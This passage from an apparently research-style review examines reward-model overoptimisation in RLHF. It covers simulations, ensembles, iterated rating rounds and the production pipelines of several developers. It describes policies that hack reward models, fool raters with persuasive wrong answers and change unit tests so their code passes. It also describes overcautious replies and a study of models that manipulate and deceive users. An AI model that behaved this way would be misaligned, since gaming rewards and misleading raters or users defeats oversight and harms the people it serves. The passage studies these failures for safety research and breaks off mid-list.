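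Overoptimisation persists because a finite set of ratings leaves most answers unconstrained. Suppose answers A and B are compared twice, with A preferred once and B preferred once. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy makes A and B equally likely. It can do this by giving each a probability of 50%, or by giving both almost none and putting nearly everything on an answer C that nobody has rated.

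Better accuracy on held-out comparisons does not appear to justify training for longer against a reward model. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimisation, whatever mix of size and data produced that loss. By contrast, Rafailov and colleagues found that among models of the same size trained with direct methods, accuracy at predicting preferences had no visible relation to the quality of the summaries. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), reports that newer reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a score did better on held-out tests, but that this advantage shrank and often reversed when developers trained policies against them. The survey also covers a result by Khalaf and colleagues that, for a broad class of methods like best-of-n,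 an initial rise in quality followed by a decline is inevitable.

### What real raters saw

Before the simulations, Stiennon and colleagues found the same pattern with human raters. They trained several summarisers against one reward model, with different penalty strengths, and asked raters to compare their summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation produced summaries that raters liked better. With stronger optimisation, raters' preference fell while the reward model predicted further improvement, and eventually predicted and actual preference were negatively correlated.

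These raters were well placed to judge because they compared summaries of under 48 tokens with short posts that they could read in full. They agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). The fall therefore probably reflects reward-model exploitation that people could see. Length still affected the raters' judgements. The trained models wrote longer summaries, and adjusting for this lowered the preference for their summaries over human-written ones by about 5 points, to about 65% for the larger model.

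In the earlier OpenAI project by Ziegler and colleagues, raters approved of summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. When raters and researchers disagree like that, rater approval may not peak at the point where the researchers would have stopped optimising.

Bai and colleagues looked for overoptimisation by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They trained policies against one reward model and used the other as an independent check. The two gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores, which suggests that the policies had begun to exploit its particular errors. Crowdworkers who compared versions of the policy saved during training found large improvements, but their size did not match the reward model's predictions.

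A policy can also be past its peak on some prompts and short of it on others, which an average over all prompts would hide. Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. Their harmlessness scores were at the top of the range in the rated data, while their helpfulness scores still had room to grow. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

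### Why these curves miss rater-fooling

Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that its design leaves out the mismatch between labels and what people actually want. The sponge riddle illustrates what this can hide. Out of 30,000 answers, the proxy scored highest one about potholes letting in water and damaging vehicles. The gold model gave this answer 0.55 and "A sponge" 0.48, so it counts as an improvement on the gold curve. The direct preference experiments have the same problem, because an answer that fools GPT-4 raises the win rate.

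The split-data test has a similar limitation. Both reward models learned from the same pool of crowdworkers, so any weakness the workers shared, such as their tendency to prefer replies with dead links, would appear in both models and leave their scores in agreement. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the two models may fail in the same way. In one of their tests, the reward models strongly preferred a reply that claimed to have run a Google search and got details of the US electoral system wrong over one that admitted not knowing. Bai and colleagues suspect that the models scored the first reply too highly because a person had written it, while the training data contained only model-written replies. But hurried raters might have made the same choice, and we can't tell the two explanations apart from the score alone.

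Curves from real raters measure approval, which includes whatever the raters miss. Suppose, as an invented case, that approval and true quality both follow the reinforcement learning formula with a = 1, but that b is 0.3 for approval and 0.4 for true quality because raters overlook some of the damage:

| KL divergence | Rater approval | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.58 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 2.46 | 1.79 |
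| 106 | 3.09 | 0.69 |

At KL 4, approval and true quality are almost equal, so a short experiment would find little rater-fooling. Between KL 20 and KL 106, approval keeps rising while true quality falls. A developer who asks raters to choose the best saved version will pick the one at KL 106, which has lost more than half of the best possible gain in true quality. If raters notice all the damage, approval matches true quality and the developer picks the version with the highest true quality.

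Under these assumptions, how much rater-fooling a study finds depends heavily on how far it optimises the model. Monitoring by human raters protects a developer against the visible decline after KL 106 but not against the hidden decline before it. To locate the hidden decline, researchers would have to compare human verdicts with the answers' actual correctness at several points in one run. Wen and colleagues made this comparison only before training and at the end.

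## What do production developers refresh each round, and what do they reuse?

The curves in the previous section come from reward models that stay fixed while the policy moves away from them. Developers who train models for release often collect new ratings along the way, which should postpone the decline. But they also reuse parts of earlier rounds, such as old ratings, an old reward model or the same raters, and the errors in these carry over.

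### Anthropic's weekly updates

Bai and colleagues thought their reward models were unreliable at high scores because the rating data contained too few very good answers, so they used their best current policy to generate more.

They started from a 52-billion-parameter model that they had trained to behave as if a set of example conversations with a helpful assistant came before every chat. Crowdworkers made 44,000 comparisons of its replies for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. A reward model trained on these then picked the best of several replies, usually 16, and crowdworkers compared the picks. This added 52,000 helpfulness comparisons and 2,000 for harmlessness. About five weeks of "iterated online" training followed, with a new cycle roughly every week:

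1. The team trained the best policy it could and put it into the chat interface.
2. Crowdworkers chatted with it and chose between two replies at each turn. The team often made several policies available at once, saved at different points in training and from different cycles.
3. The team mixed the new comparisons with all the old ones and trained new reward models from scratch.
4. It trained new policies against these reward models, starting again from the original 52-billion-parameter model.

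Training narrows the range of answers a policy gives, so showing several versions at once produced more varied data than one policy alone would have. It also let the team compare versions to see whether its models were improving.

Each restart undid the policy's drift, but the comparison data accumulated slowly. The online weeks added 22,000 comparisons, about 4,400 a week, all for helpfulness. These made up 19% of the final 118,000 helpfulness comparisons, so the last reward model learned about helpfulness mostly from weaker models' answers. It agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of held-out comparisons from the first dataset, 70% from the best-of-16 stage and 67% from the online stage, whose answers were most like those it would have to score next.

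### Did the online data help?

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the online models to models trained only on the first two datasets. But the online models had also trained on about 20% more data and with better settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They trained one policy on the 44,000 original helpfulness comparisons and another on the same number drawn equally from all three stages, keeping everything else the same. Crowdworkers compared versions saved at several points in the two runs and clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

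This is good evidence that ratings of better models are more useful than the same number of ratings of the starting model. It is weaker evidence for weekly updating, because a third of the mixture came from the best-of-16 stage, which needed no policy training. Bai and colleagues also suspect that their crowdworkers got better over the project, in which case the newer ratings were more accurate for reasons unrelated to the models.

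The comparison can't distinguish better answers from more convincing ones, because the judges came from the same crowdworking operation that supplied the training ratings. If the later ratings had taught the policy to hide its mistakes from these people, that would also have increased its winning margin.

The final reward model's predictions were more favorable than the crowdworkers' judgments, but much of that gap came from how the team measured it. During training, the reward model scored single replies added to conversations that other models had written, while crowdworkers held whole conversations with the policy. When the team used the reward model to score the crowdworkers' conversations instead, the gap shrank considerably. The rest may be reward-model exploitation that remained after five weeks of updates.

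### Larger rounds at Meta

Meta used far more ratings for its open chat model, according to *Llama 2* (2023). Its annotators delivered 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356. The total is about 166 times as many as Wen and colleagues used for their smaller reward model, but under Aouad and colleagues' proposed logarithmic rule, it would support a KL budget only about 56% larger. The last three batches made up 45% of the total, so a much larger share of Meta's pool came from recent policies than of Anthropic's. Meta says that it used no data from its own users, unlike developers who also train on live signals such as thumbs-up clicks.

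Meta trained five versions of the policy, RLHF-V1 to V5. Before each new version, it gathered ratings of the latest models' answers, because it expected a reward model to lose accuracy quickly on answers unlike those in its training data. It trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and improved them as ratings arrived. Up to V4, it trained the policy by rejection sampling. The most recent model generated several answers to each prompt, the best available reward model selected one, and Meta trained the next version to imitate the selected answers. For V5, it added PPO on top of rejection sampling.

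Meta started each version again from the base model. At first, it trained each one only on answers from the previous version, and some skills got worse. V3, for example, was worse at rhyming than earlier versions. Meta then added the best answers from all previous versions, which it says fixed this. Reusing old material can therefore keep a model from losing skills, although here the reused answers had been picked by an older reward model.

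New ratings also became less informative as the policy improved. Annotators marked how much better their preferred answer was, and the share of "negligibly better" or unsure verdicts rose sharply over the batches. The helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 81% of comparisons when annotators saw a large difference, but on only 55% of these near-ties, compared with 50% for guessing.

For its next generation, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta ran six rounds. In each round, it trained the reward model on all the ratings collected so far, then trained the policy with DPO mainly on the most recent ratings, so that the training pairs resembled the current policy's answers. It dropped near-ties from both sets of ratings and made the prompts harder as the model improved. Each round started from a pretrained model, which Meta first trained to imitate good answers, including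 ones that the reward model had picked from 10 to 30 attempts by an earlier round's best policy. Meta published each subject's share of the ratings (82% were general English) but not the number of ratings, in total or per round.

### Rounds without new human ratings

Human ratings are too expensive for most open projects, so *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a reward model trained on public preference datasets. In each of three rounds, the team's 8-billion-parameter policy wrote 16 answers to each of 20,000 new prompts. The reward model ranked the answers, and the best and worst became a training pair. The team then ran DPO on all the pairs so far. Unlike Anthropic, it continued from the previous round's policy, which halved the training time with no visible loss of performance. The policy wrote new answers in every round, but the reward model stayed the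 same and nobody rated the answers.

More rounds clearly improved scores on chat benchmarks judged by a language model. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares answers with a reference model's and adjusts for length, the win rate was 10% before preference training, 23% after ordinary DPO on an existing dataset and 31% after the three rounds. On six benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge, coding and truthfulness, the three-round model scored within 1.5 points of the ordinary DPO model, and slightly lower on two. The extra rounds seem to have changed how the policy presented its answers much more than how often it was right. A clearer answer deserves a better score, so this isn't evidence of rater-fooling, but the judge's verdicts alone could not have ruled it out.

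Dong and colleagues write that iteration amplified the frozen reward model's bias toward longer answers. Its scores had an average correlation of only 0.06 with length on the starting model's answers, but the final policy's answers were much longer. When the researchers subtracted a small penalty for each character, answers became about 42% shorter and the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose to 38%. Human raters might have marked down the padding in the second round, but with a frozen reward model the researchers had to notice it themselves.

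Large developers have since used similar arrangements. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes how NVIDIA trained Llama-Nemotron Super, a 49-billion-parameter model, with two rounds of a method related to DPO, using a reward model it had trained for an earlier project. The score on Arena-Hard, another benchmark judged by a language model, rose from 69 to 88. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had the model judge its own answers to open-ended prompts against written criteria. To stop the judge falling behind the policy, Moonshot kept updating it on tasks whose answers a program can check. This requires no new human ratings, but it refreshes the judge only on those tasks. Moonshot also warns that its criteria, which forbid hedging, may favour confident-sounding answers to questions that have no clear answer.

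Disclosure has not improved steadily. When Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it said it alternated between training the model and using it to filter out easy prompts, but did not say how many rounds or ratings it used.

| Pipeline | Rounds | New human ratings per round | Reward model | Where each policy starts | Checks beyond the training reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | About 5, weekly | About 4,400 on average | Retrained from scratch on all ratings | Same original model | Crowdworkers, including those who supplied ratings |
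| *Llama 2*, 2023 | 5 versions, 14 weekly batches | 5,561 to 249,356 per batch; split between versions undisclosed | Retrained as ratings arrived | Base model | Second reward model, GPT-4, human raters |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024 | 6 | Undisclosed | Retrained on all ratings so far | Pretrained model | Benchmarks, human raters |
| Dong and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | None | Frozen, trained on public data | Previous policy | Benchmarks, small human check |
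| *Llama-Nemotron*, 2025 | 2 | None reported | Frozen, from an earlier project | Unclear | Benchmarks |
| *Kimi K2*, 2025 | Continuous | Undisclosed | The model itself, updated on checkable tasks | Continues | Benchmarks |

### What developers carry over

Pooling old ratings with new ones is the mildest kind of reuse, because the new ratings can still outweigh the old. Their influence depends on their share of the pool, and Anthropic's pool contained much less recent data than Meta's. Old ratings can also help because they cover many kinds of answers, which makes a reward model trained on them less likely to be badly wrong when a policy produces an unusual one.

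A frozen reward model, such as the one Dong and colleagues used, gets no new ratings that could outvote its errors.

A developer that uses a reward model or ratings from elsewhere also takes on the habits of the raters behind them. Meta mixed its own ratings with public datasets, including Anthropic's earlier crowdworker comparisons. It saw no harm and hoped the variety would make the reward model harder to exploit. But some of the Anthropic crowdworkers' preference for replies with dead links may have reached Meta's reward models through the data, even if Meta's own raters didn't share it.

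Finally, developers can reuse the reward model to help decide which policy is best. At each version of Llama 2, Meta first compared candidate policies by their scores from its latest reward models, then confirmed major versions with human raters. Because those scores could diverge from human preferences, Meta added a second reward model trained on public datasets, which showed no sign of divergence. This was a weak check because Meta's own reward models had also trained on public datasets, so the two probably shared some errors. When GPT-4 judged Llama 2 against ChatGPT, Llama 2 still won, but by less than Meta's reward model had suggested.

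A similar problem affected part of the coding data for Llama 3. Meta had the model write a solution and the unit tests for it, and when a solution failed, the model could change either the code or the tests. Only examples that passed went into training. Running the code provides an outside check, but a weaker one when the model can change the tests. Meta had added execution because training its largest model on that model's own unchecked output did not help and sometimes made it worse.

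### Why the same errors come back

Suppose a developer trains for several rounds against one reward model, each time starting from the previous policy and penalising drift only from that policy. Each round multiplies an answer's probability by e^(r/β) at the optimum, so after k rounds the policy is

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

which is the same as one round with a penalty k times weaker. Now suppose the reward model scores a certain kind of wrong answer 0.5 points too high, and β = 1. The error alone raises the odds of such answers by a factor of 1.65 in the first round. After six rounds, the factor is e³, or about 20.

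If the developer retrains the reward model every round and its errors are independent from round to round, they partly cancel. Six random errors of about 0.5 points add up to roughly 0.5 × √6 = 1.2 points, for a factor of 3.4. Real pipelines fall between this case and reusing one reward model, because pooled ratings make successive reward models similar. But every retrained model learns the raters' own errors at full strength. If raters overrate the same wrong answers by 0.5 points in all six rounds, the errors add up to 3 points and the factor is about 20 again.

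Measuring drift from the original model in every round limits this compounding, and Dong and colleagues did so even though they continued from the previous policy. Restarting from the base model also helps, and *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found it to be the most robust option in simulations. But restarting the weights does not undo earlier selection if the new policy learns from its predecessor's best answers, as in both Meta pipelines. Suppose a policy has learned perfectly to give the answer a reward model would pick from 20 attempts. If the same reward model then picks the best of 20 answers from that policy, the result is as extreme as the best of 400 from the original. After a third round, it is as extreme as the best of 8,000. Imitation is never that exact, and Meta changed its reward models between rounds, so the real figures must be much lower. Still, a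 developer who restarts every round could optimise heavily against whatever the successive reward models have in common.

### What ensembles repair

Developers can make reward models harder to exploit by training several and combining their scores, since an exploit that works on one may not work on the others. Thomas Coste and colleagues tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a gold reward model in place of raters, as Gao and colleagues had done. They trained five proxy reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared averaging the scores with two more cautious rules. The first takes the lowest score, and the second subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average, which penalizes answers the proxies disagree on.

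Suppose one answer scores 1 with all five models, while another scores 5 with one model and 0.5 with the other four. The second answer has the higher average, at 1.4, but the first has the higher minimum. The cautious rules therefore remove exploits that raise the scores from only one or two models.

With best-of-n sampling, the cautious rules practically eliminated overoptimisation and improved the final gold reward by up to 70% over a single reward model. They also worked when Coste and colleagues reversed 25% of the labels to imitate raters' mistakes, whereas the plain average still overoptimised. The reversed labels were chosen at random, though, so they resemble careless mistakes more than errors that all raters share. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation on their own, but preventing it required a small KL penalty, which did not lower the gold reward.

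Training five large reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces this by giving one reward model three output layers that share all the layers below them. With a proxy of 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model of 6.7 billion, the shared model reached about the same gold reward as three separate models, and both approaches avoided the decline that a single reward model produced. The shared model needed one pass over the data, while each separate model needed three. Meta used a loosely related method for Llama 3, averaging the weights of reward models from runs with different data or settings, but did not report how much this reduced exploitation.

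In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with similar accuracy on ordinary test data could give very different scores once a policy had trained against one of them. Combining reward models into ensembles helped, and it helped more when the members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in their fine-tuning on preference data. But some exploits worked against every ensemble because all its members made the same mistake. For example, policies trained for helpfulness drifted towards formatting answers as lists.

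A little arithmetic shows why adding members cannot fix this. If each of n reward models has error variance σ², and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ, the variance of their average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

Averaging the scores of five models cuts the error variance to 20% of a single model's if their errors are independent, but only to 60% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, adding more models can't bring the variance below 50%. Taking the lowest score instead of the average doesn't help when all five models overrate an answer, because even the lowest score is too high.

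For mistakes that raters consistently make, the correlation between ensemble members' errors is close to 1, because every member learns from the same verdicts. A cautious ensemble might even raise the share of wrong answers that raters accept, because it discourages exploits that fool only some reward models but leaves the policy free to use those that also fool people.

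## Does collecting fresh ratings over many rounds reduce exploitation?

In most experiments that compare a refreshed reward model with a frozen one, refreshing reduces reward-model exploitation, sometimes by a lot. But fresh ratings, like ensembles, don't correct the raters' own mistakes. Their effect on rater-fooling depends on who gives the ratings. When a policy can manipulate its raters, repeated rounds can make rater-fooling worse.

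Fresh ratings are new samples of human approval, R^human. They reduce the reward model's error, R^train − R^human, but do not change the raters' error, R^human − R*.

### An example with three answers

Suppose a policy can answer a question correctly, with obvious junk, or with something persuasive but wrong. The reward model was trained on answers from an earlier policy that never wrote this kind of junk, and it happens to score junk highest.

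| Answer | True quality | Reward model's score | Rater approval | Reward model's error | Raters' error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0.65 | 0.70 | −0.05 | −0.30 |
| Obvious junk | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | +0.80 | +0.10 |
| Persuasive but wrong | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 | +0.80 |

In round one, training moves the policy to the junk answer. The developer then collects ratings of all three answers and retrains the reward model, which now gives 0.70, 0.10 and 0.80, matching the raters exactly. In round two, the policy moves to the persuasive wrong answer. Approval and the false positive rate both rise from 10% to 80%, but the policy is as wrong as it was before. Rater-fooling therefore appears in the same round in which the reward model becomes accurate.

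Now suppose the developer gives raters more time or a way to check sources, and their approval of the persuasive answer falls to 0.50. The next reward model ranks the correct answer first, at 0.70, and training moves the policy toward it. These raters still accept the wrong answer half the time they see it, but the policy now rarely writes it. Raters can make mistakes often, as long as they approve the correct answer more often than the most persuasive wrong answer the policy can write, which gets harder as the policy becomes more persuasive.

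The result also depends on which answers the developer has rated. If raters see only the junk answer, retraining the reward model corrects only that score, giving 0.65, 0.10 and 0.60. The policy then settles on the correct answer in round two, because the reward model still underrates the persuasive one. This outcome is lucky, and it is less likely for developers who collect varied ratings, as Anthropic did by showing raters answers from several policies at once. Better coverage can therefore make rater-fooling appear in an earlier round.

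### Frozen and refreshed rewards in video games

The early evidence comes from video games, where the score measures true quality. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents on comparisons of short clips of their behaviour. A variant that gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, instead of throughout, did poorly. As the agent's behaviour changed, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part produced strange play. In Pong, a simulated table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long volleys.

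Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested freezing more directly in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents on nine Atari games using recordings of an expert player and up to 6,800 comparisons of clips lasting about 1.7 seconds. They collected 500 comparisons at the start and the rest over the course of training. In most runs, a program replaced the human rater and picked the clip in which the agent scored more points.

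Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward model from the best run of each game, froze it and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained with a changing reward model, although a fully trained reward model should make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. It found loopholes, and its predicted reward climbed while its game score collapsed. They found persistent reward hacking only with frozen feedback. With continuing feedback, performance sometimes dropped while the predicted reward rose, but performance recovered because raters could mark down a new exploit once it became common.

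The frozen reward models failed even though each had learned from thousands of comparisons and had already been used to train a successful agent. This suggests that a reward model that is reliable for the policies it was trained alongside can be unreliable for a new one. Developers who reuse a reward model from an earlier project, as NVIDIA did for Llama-Nemotron, may have the same problem.

Ibarz and colleagues also trained some agents on ratings from paid contractors, which arrived throughout training, as the program's did. The contractors' ratings gave better results than the program's in one game, Beamrider, similar results in most others, and clearly worse results in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The worse results were partly due to contractors trying to encourage promising behaviour, for example by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular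 direction. The reward models learned this preference, and agents got stuck repeating fruitless moves. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors also penalised dying, which the game's score does not, and the game was very sensitive to labelling mistakes.

These contractors' ratings differed consistently from the game score, though nobody had fooled them, and collecting more ratings did not remove the difference. Fresh ratings fixed the loopholes when the rater was a program that had access to the game score, but helped less when the rater was a person with different ideas about good play.

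### Four simulated rounds with language models

Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi ran the most systematic test on language models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a gold reward model in place of raters. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 410 million, and the proxy reward models 70 million or 160 million.

In each round, the current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model marked the better one. The researchers trained a new proxy on these preferences, then trained a policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps, checking it every 300 steps on 2,000 unseen instructions. They ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for nearly every configuration. The KL penalty was 0.0001 per unit, so even a KL divergence of 200 lowered the policy's reward by only 0.02 points. The penalty therefore did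 little to prevent overoptimisation, and most of any protection had to come from the reward model.

In round one, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and eventually fell below zero. By round four, policies that restarted from the original model kept positive scores at the same divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores shrank by less each round, and most methods levelled off after the third. A small amount of overoptimisation remained in every configuration after four rounds.

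The averages don't show some of the remaining error. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores after putting both on the same scale. The distributions became more alike until the policy's answers resembled the ones the proxy had trained on, then moved apart as the policy drifted further. This happened in every round, though fastest in round one. So each refresh moved the region where the reward model was reliable, but a policy that trained for long enough still left that region.

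The researchers varied three things that developers have to decide.

Training on the pooled ratings from all rounds worked best, especially at KL divergences of 50 to 200. Sampling from all rounds to keep the dataset at a constant size came next, slightly ahead of training on only the newest ratings. But the pooled dataset was four times as large as the others by round four, and more ratings reduce overoptimisation whatever their age. Training on only the newest 1,000 ratings still greatly improved on round one without increasing the number of ratings, so freshness itself helped. A run with 4,000 ratings of the starting model's answers would have shown how much of the pooled result came from quantity alone.

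The researchers tried three ways of combining all the reward models trained so far: averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging their weights. With the 70-million-parameter proxies, averaging the scores or the weights was no better overall than using the newest reward model. With the 160-million-parameter proxies, averaging the scores or taking the lowest worked nearly as well as pooling the ratings by the fourth round. Keeping old ratings is therefore the safer choice for a developer with small reward models, although retraining takes more compute with every round.

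Restarting the policy from the original model each round was the most robust option. Policies that continued from the previous round began each new round far from the original model. Those that had overoptimised did so again in round two, and their average gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four. Policies that trained on the same kind of sampled ratings but restarted each time improved in every round. Starting from a point between the weights of the previous round's starting policy and its trained policy gave steady improvement on average, but did not fix the runs that had gone most wrong.

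Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to recover to the loss of variety that comes with prolonged optimisation. If a policy gives nearly the same answer every time, reinforcement learning has few different answers to favour. Comparing those answers is presumably also uninformative, since they are versions of the same bad answer. Fresh ratings can show a developer that such a policy is bad without helping training improve it. Dong and colleagues continued training from the previous policy without visible loss, but they penalised drift from the original model throughout.

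The improvement over round one may be larger than a well-funded developer would see if it started with 100,000 ratings. The first reward model had only 1,000 comparisons, about half of what Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models needed to do much better than chance. That threshold may not apply to a different set-up, but the first reward model was probably weak, which partly explains the collapse in round one.

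The larger limitation, shared by all gold-model studies, is that the simulated rater cannot be fooled. In the example, the experiment contains correct answers and junk, but no answer that is persuasive and wrong. If the gold model has a weakness, perhaps inherited from the human preferences it learned, a policy that exploits that weakness better in each round appears to improve.

In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues describe where repeated rounds might end up, using the idea of a "performatively stable" model from research on predictions that change what they predict. A reward model is stable if a developer can optimise a policy against it, collect new ratings, retrain it and get the same reward model back. They note that training may not reach a stable model, because a small change in the reward model can cause a large change in the policy. In the example, the reward model from round two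 is stable. The policy gives the persuasive wrong answer, 80% of raters approve it, and retraining changes nothing. Convergence over many rounds is therefore a sign that the reward model matches the raters' judgments, which may be wrong.

### Can retraining reinforce the reward model's errors?

A study from 2026 challenges the view that retraining at least repairs the reward model. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that a policy can exploit an error and then supply data that reinforces it. Ordinary training treats the reward model as fixed while the policy changes. But the policy's answers become the next round's rating data, so they also affect future scores. Gauthier and colleagues derive the reward that a policy would maximise if training took this into account. For the simplest case, in which raters score single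 answers, their practical version is

$$r(x,y) - \gamma\,\big(r(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\,\lVert \nabla_\phi r(x,y) \rVert^2$$

Here r is the reward model's score, U is the score it should have given, and the squared gradient measures how strongly retraining on this answer would change the answer's own score. The coefficient γ sets the strength of the correction, which lowers the scores of answers that the reward model overrates and raises the scores of those it underrates.

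They first tested the idea on a small artificial problem with a known best action. Ordinary retraining moved towards the best action and then drifted away, while the corrected version reached it. The reward model was a tiny network trained on only the 50 most recent ratings. Each iteration added 5 new ratings, so each rating was used for about 10 of the 4,000 iterations. The failure was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward, and a larger one substantially improved ordinary retraining. These conditions make the result compatible with the finding by Wolf and colleagues that pooling all ratings works best. Retraining is riskier when a small reward model loses what it learned about answers the policy no longer gives.

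The language-model test trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy for 500 iterations. At each iteration, the policy wrote eight answers and trained on the one with the highest score. A frozen copy of the same model acted as the rater, and only the last layer of the reward model was trained. On 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, a separate language model preferred the corrected policy in 63.2% of untied comparisons, but that version queried the rater while choosing answers, which ordinary training does not do. A version that estimated the correction from changes between successive reward models won 54.6% of untied comparisons, and 374 of the 817 were ties.

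These figures show that the correction can beat ordinary retraining. The comparison didn't include a frozen reward model, so it can't show whether ordinary retraining is worse than not retraining at all. Gauthier and colleagues describe the language-model experiments as a limited proof of concept.

The correction would also do nothing about rater-fooling. U is meant to be the true human utility, but outside a simulation a developer only has ratings, so U is in effect R^human. If γ times the squared gradient is 0.5 for each of the three answers in the earlier example, the corrected scores are 0.675 for the correct answer, 0.50 for the junk and 0.70 for the persuasive wrong answer. The policy then skips the junk and moves to the persuasive wrong answer one round earlier than it would have without the correction.

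Developers can also get some of the benefit of fresh ratings without collecting any. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, repeatedly retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, reweighting them to match what the current policy writes. They report significantly better final policies than standard methods on summarisation and chat data. If this holds, some of the harm from a frozen reward model comes from fitting the wrong part of its existing data. But reweighting can't help with answers unlike any that people rated, and it keeps the raters' mistakes.

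### Raters who rewarded copying

The simulated studies can't show what happens when fresh ratings come from people with a consistent weakness. Ziegler and colleagues had such raters, supplied by Scale AI, when they trained models to summarise Reddit posts and news articles in 2019. They compared a policy trained on 60,000 ratings collected as it changed with one trained on 60,000 ratings of the original model's answers.

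Raters preferred the policy trained on fresh ratings by 64% to 36% on Reddit posts (the paper's introduction gives 71%) and by 65% to 35% on news. The policy trained on old ratings often wrote inaccurate summaries. On simpler tasks, such as continuing a story in a cheerful style, 5,000 ratings were enough and collecting fresh ratings made no difference. Each condition apparently had a single training run, and the researchers warn that results vary considerably between runs, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain.

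The policy trained on fresh ratings mostly learned to copy. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 84% on news. They preferred the first three sentences of the source to the human-written summaries even more often, in 97% and 89% of comparisons. They also preferred those three sentences to the policy's summaries in most comparisons.

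Copying helps accuracy because a sentence taken from the source is usually true. The researchers checked 30 of the copying policy's summaries from each dataset and found 26 accurate for Reddit and 29 for news, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, so the result partly reflects a policy learning the accuracy that raters were told to reward.

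Raters preferred copied text to good summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters used copying as a shortcut, since checking whether a sentence appears in the source is quicker than checking whether a paraphrase is faithful. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, raters agreed with the researchers 46% of the time, compared with about 60% agreement among the researchers and 25% expected from guessing. This is a mild case of exploitation because the raters weren't accepting false statements. Still, they approved of the summaries more than the researchers' standard of quality warranted, and retraining the reward model 19 times on fresh ratings did not close that gap.

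Fresh collection may even have made the raters' error harder to catch. Ratings had to arrive quickly enough to keep up with training, so some of a poor rater's verdicts could already have gone into the reward model by the time Scale identified that rater. The researchers recommended collecting ratings in batches instead and freezing the reward model while each policy trains, which leaves time for quality control. Anthropic's and Meta's weekly batches are closer to that design. Batches give a developer a chance to notice that raters are rewarding the wrong thing, but someone still has to compare the ratings with an independent judgement of quality.

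### Users whom the model can manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the opposite case to Wolf and colleagues. They collected fresh feedback at every iteration from users simulated by language models, who approved of some harmful answers. The feedback was a thumbs up or thumbs down from these users, not ratings from paid annotators.

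The policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that had already had safety training. At each iteration, it talked with simulated users, who marked conversations as especially good or especially bad. The researchers then trained it with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single answers labelled good or bad rather than from pairs. They repeated this cycle until approval stopped rising. The policy had no separate reward model to exploit, so it gained approval mostly by changing what users approved of or what they knew.

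The conversations started from 128,000 generated situations of four kinds:

- In therapy-style chats, users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug use, and approved if they got it.
- In booking tasks, the model tried to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, and gave better feedback afterwards if they did it.
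- In political conversations, users approved of agreement with their views.

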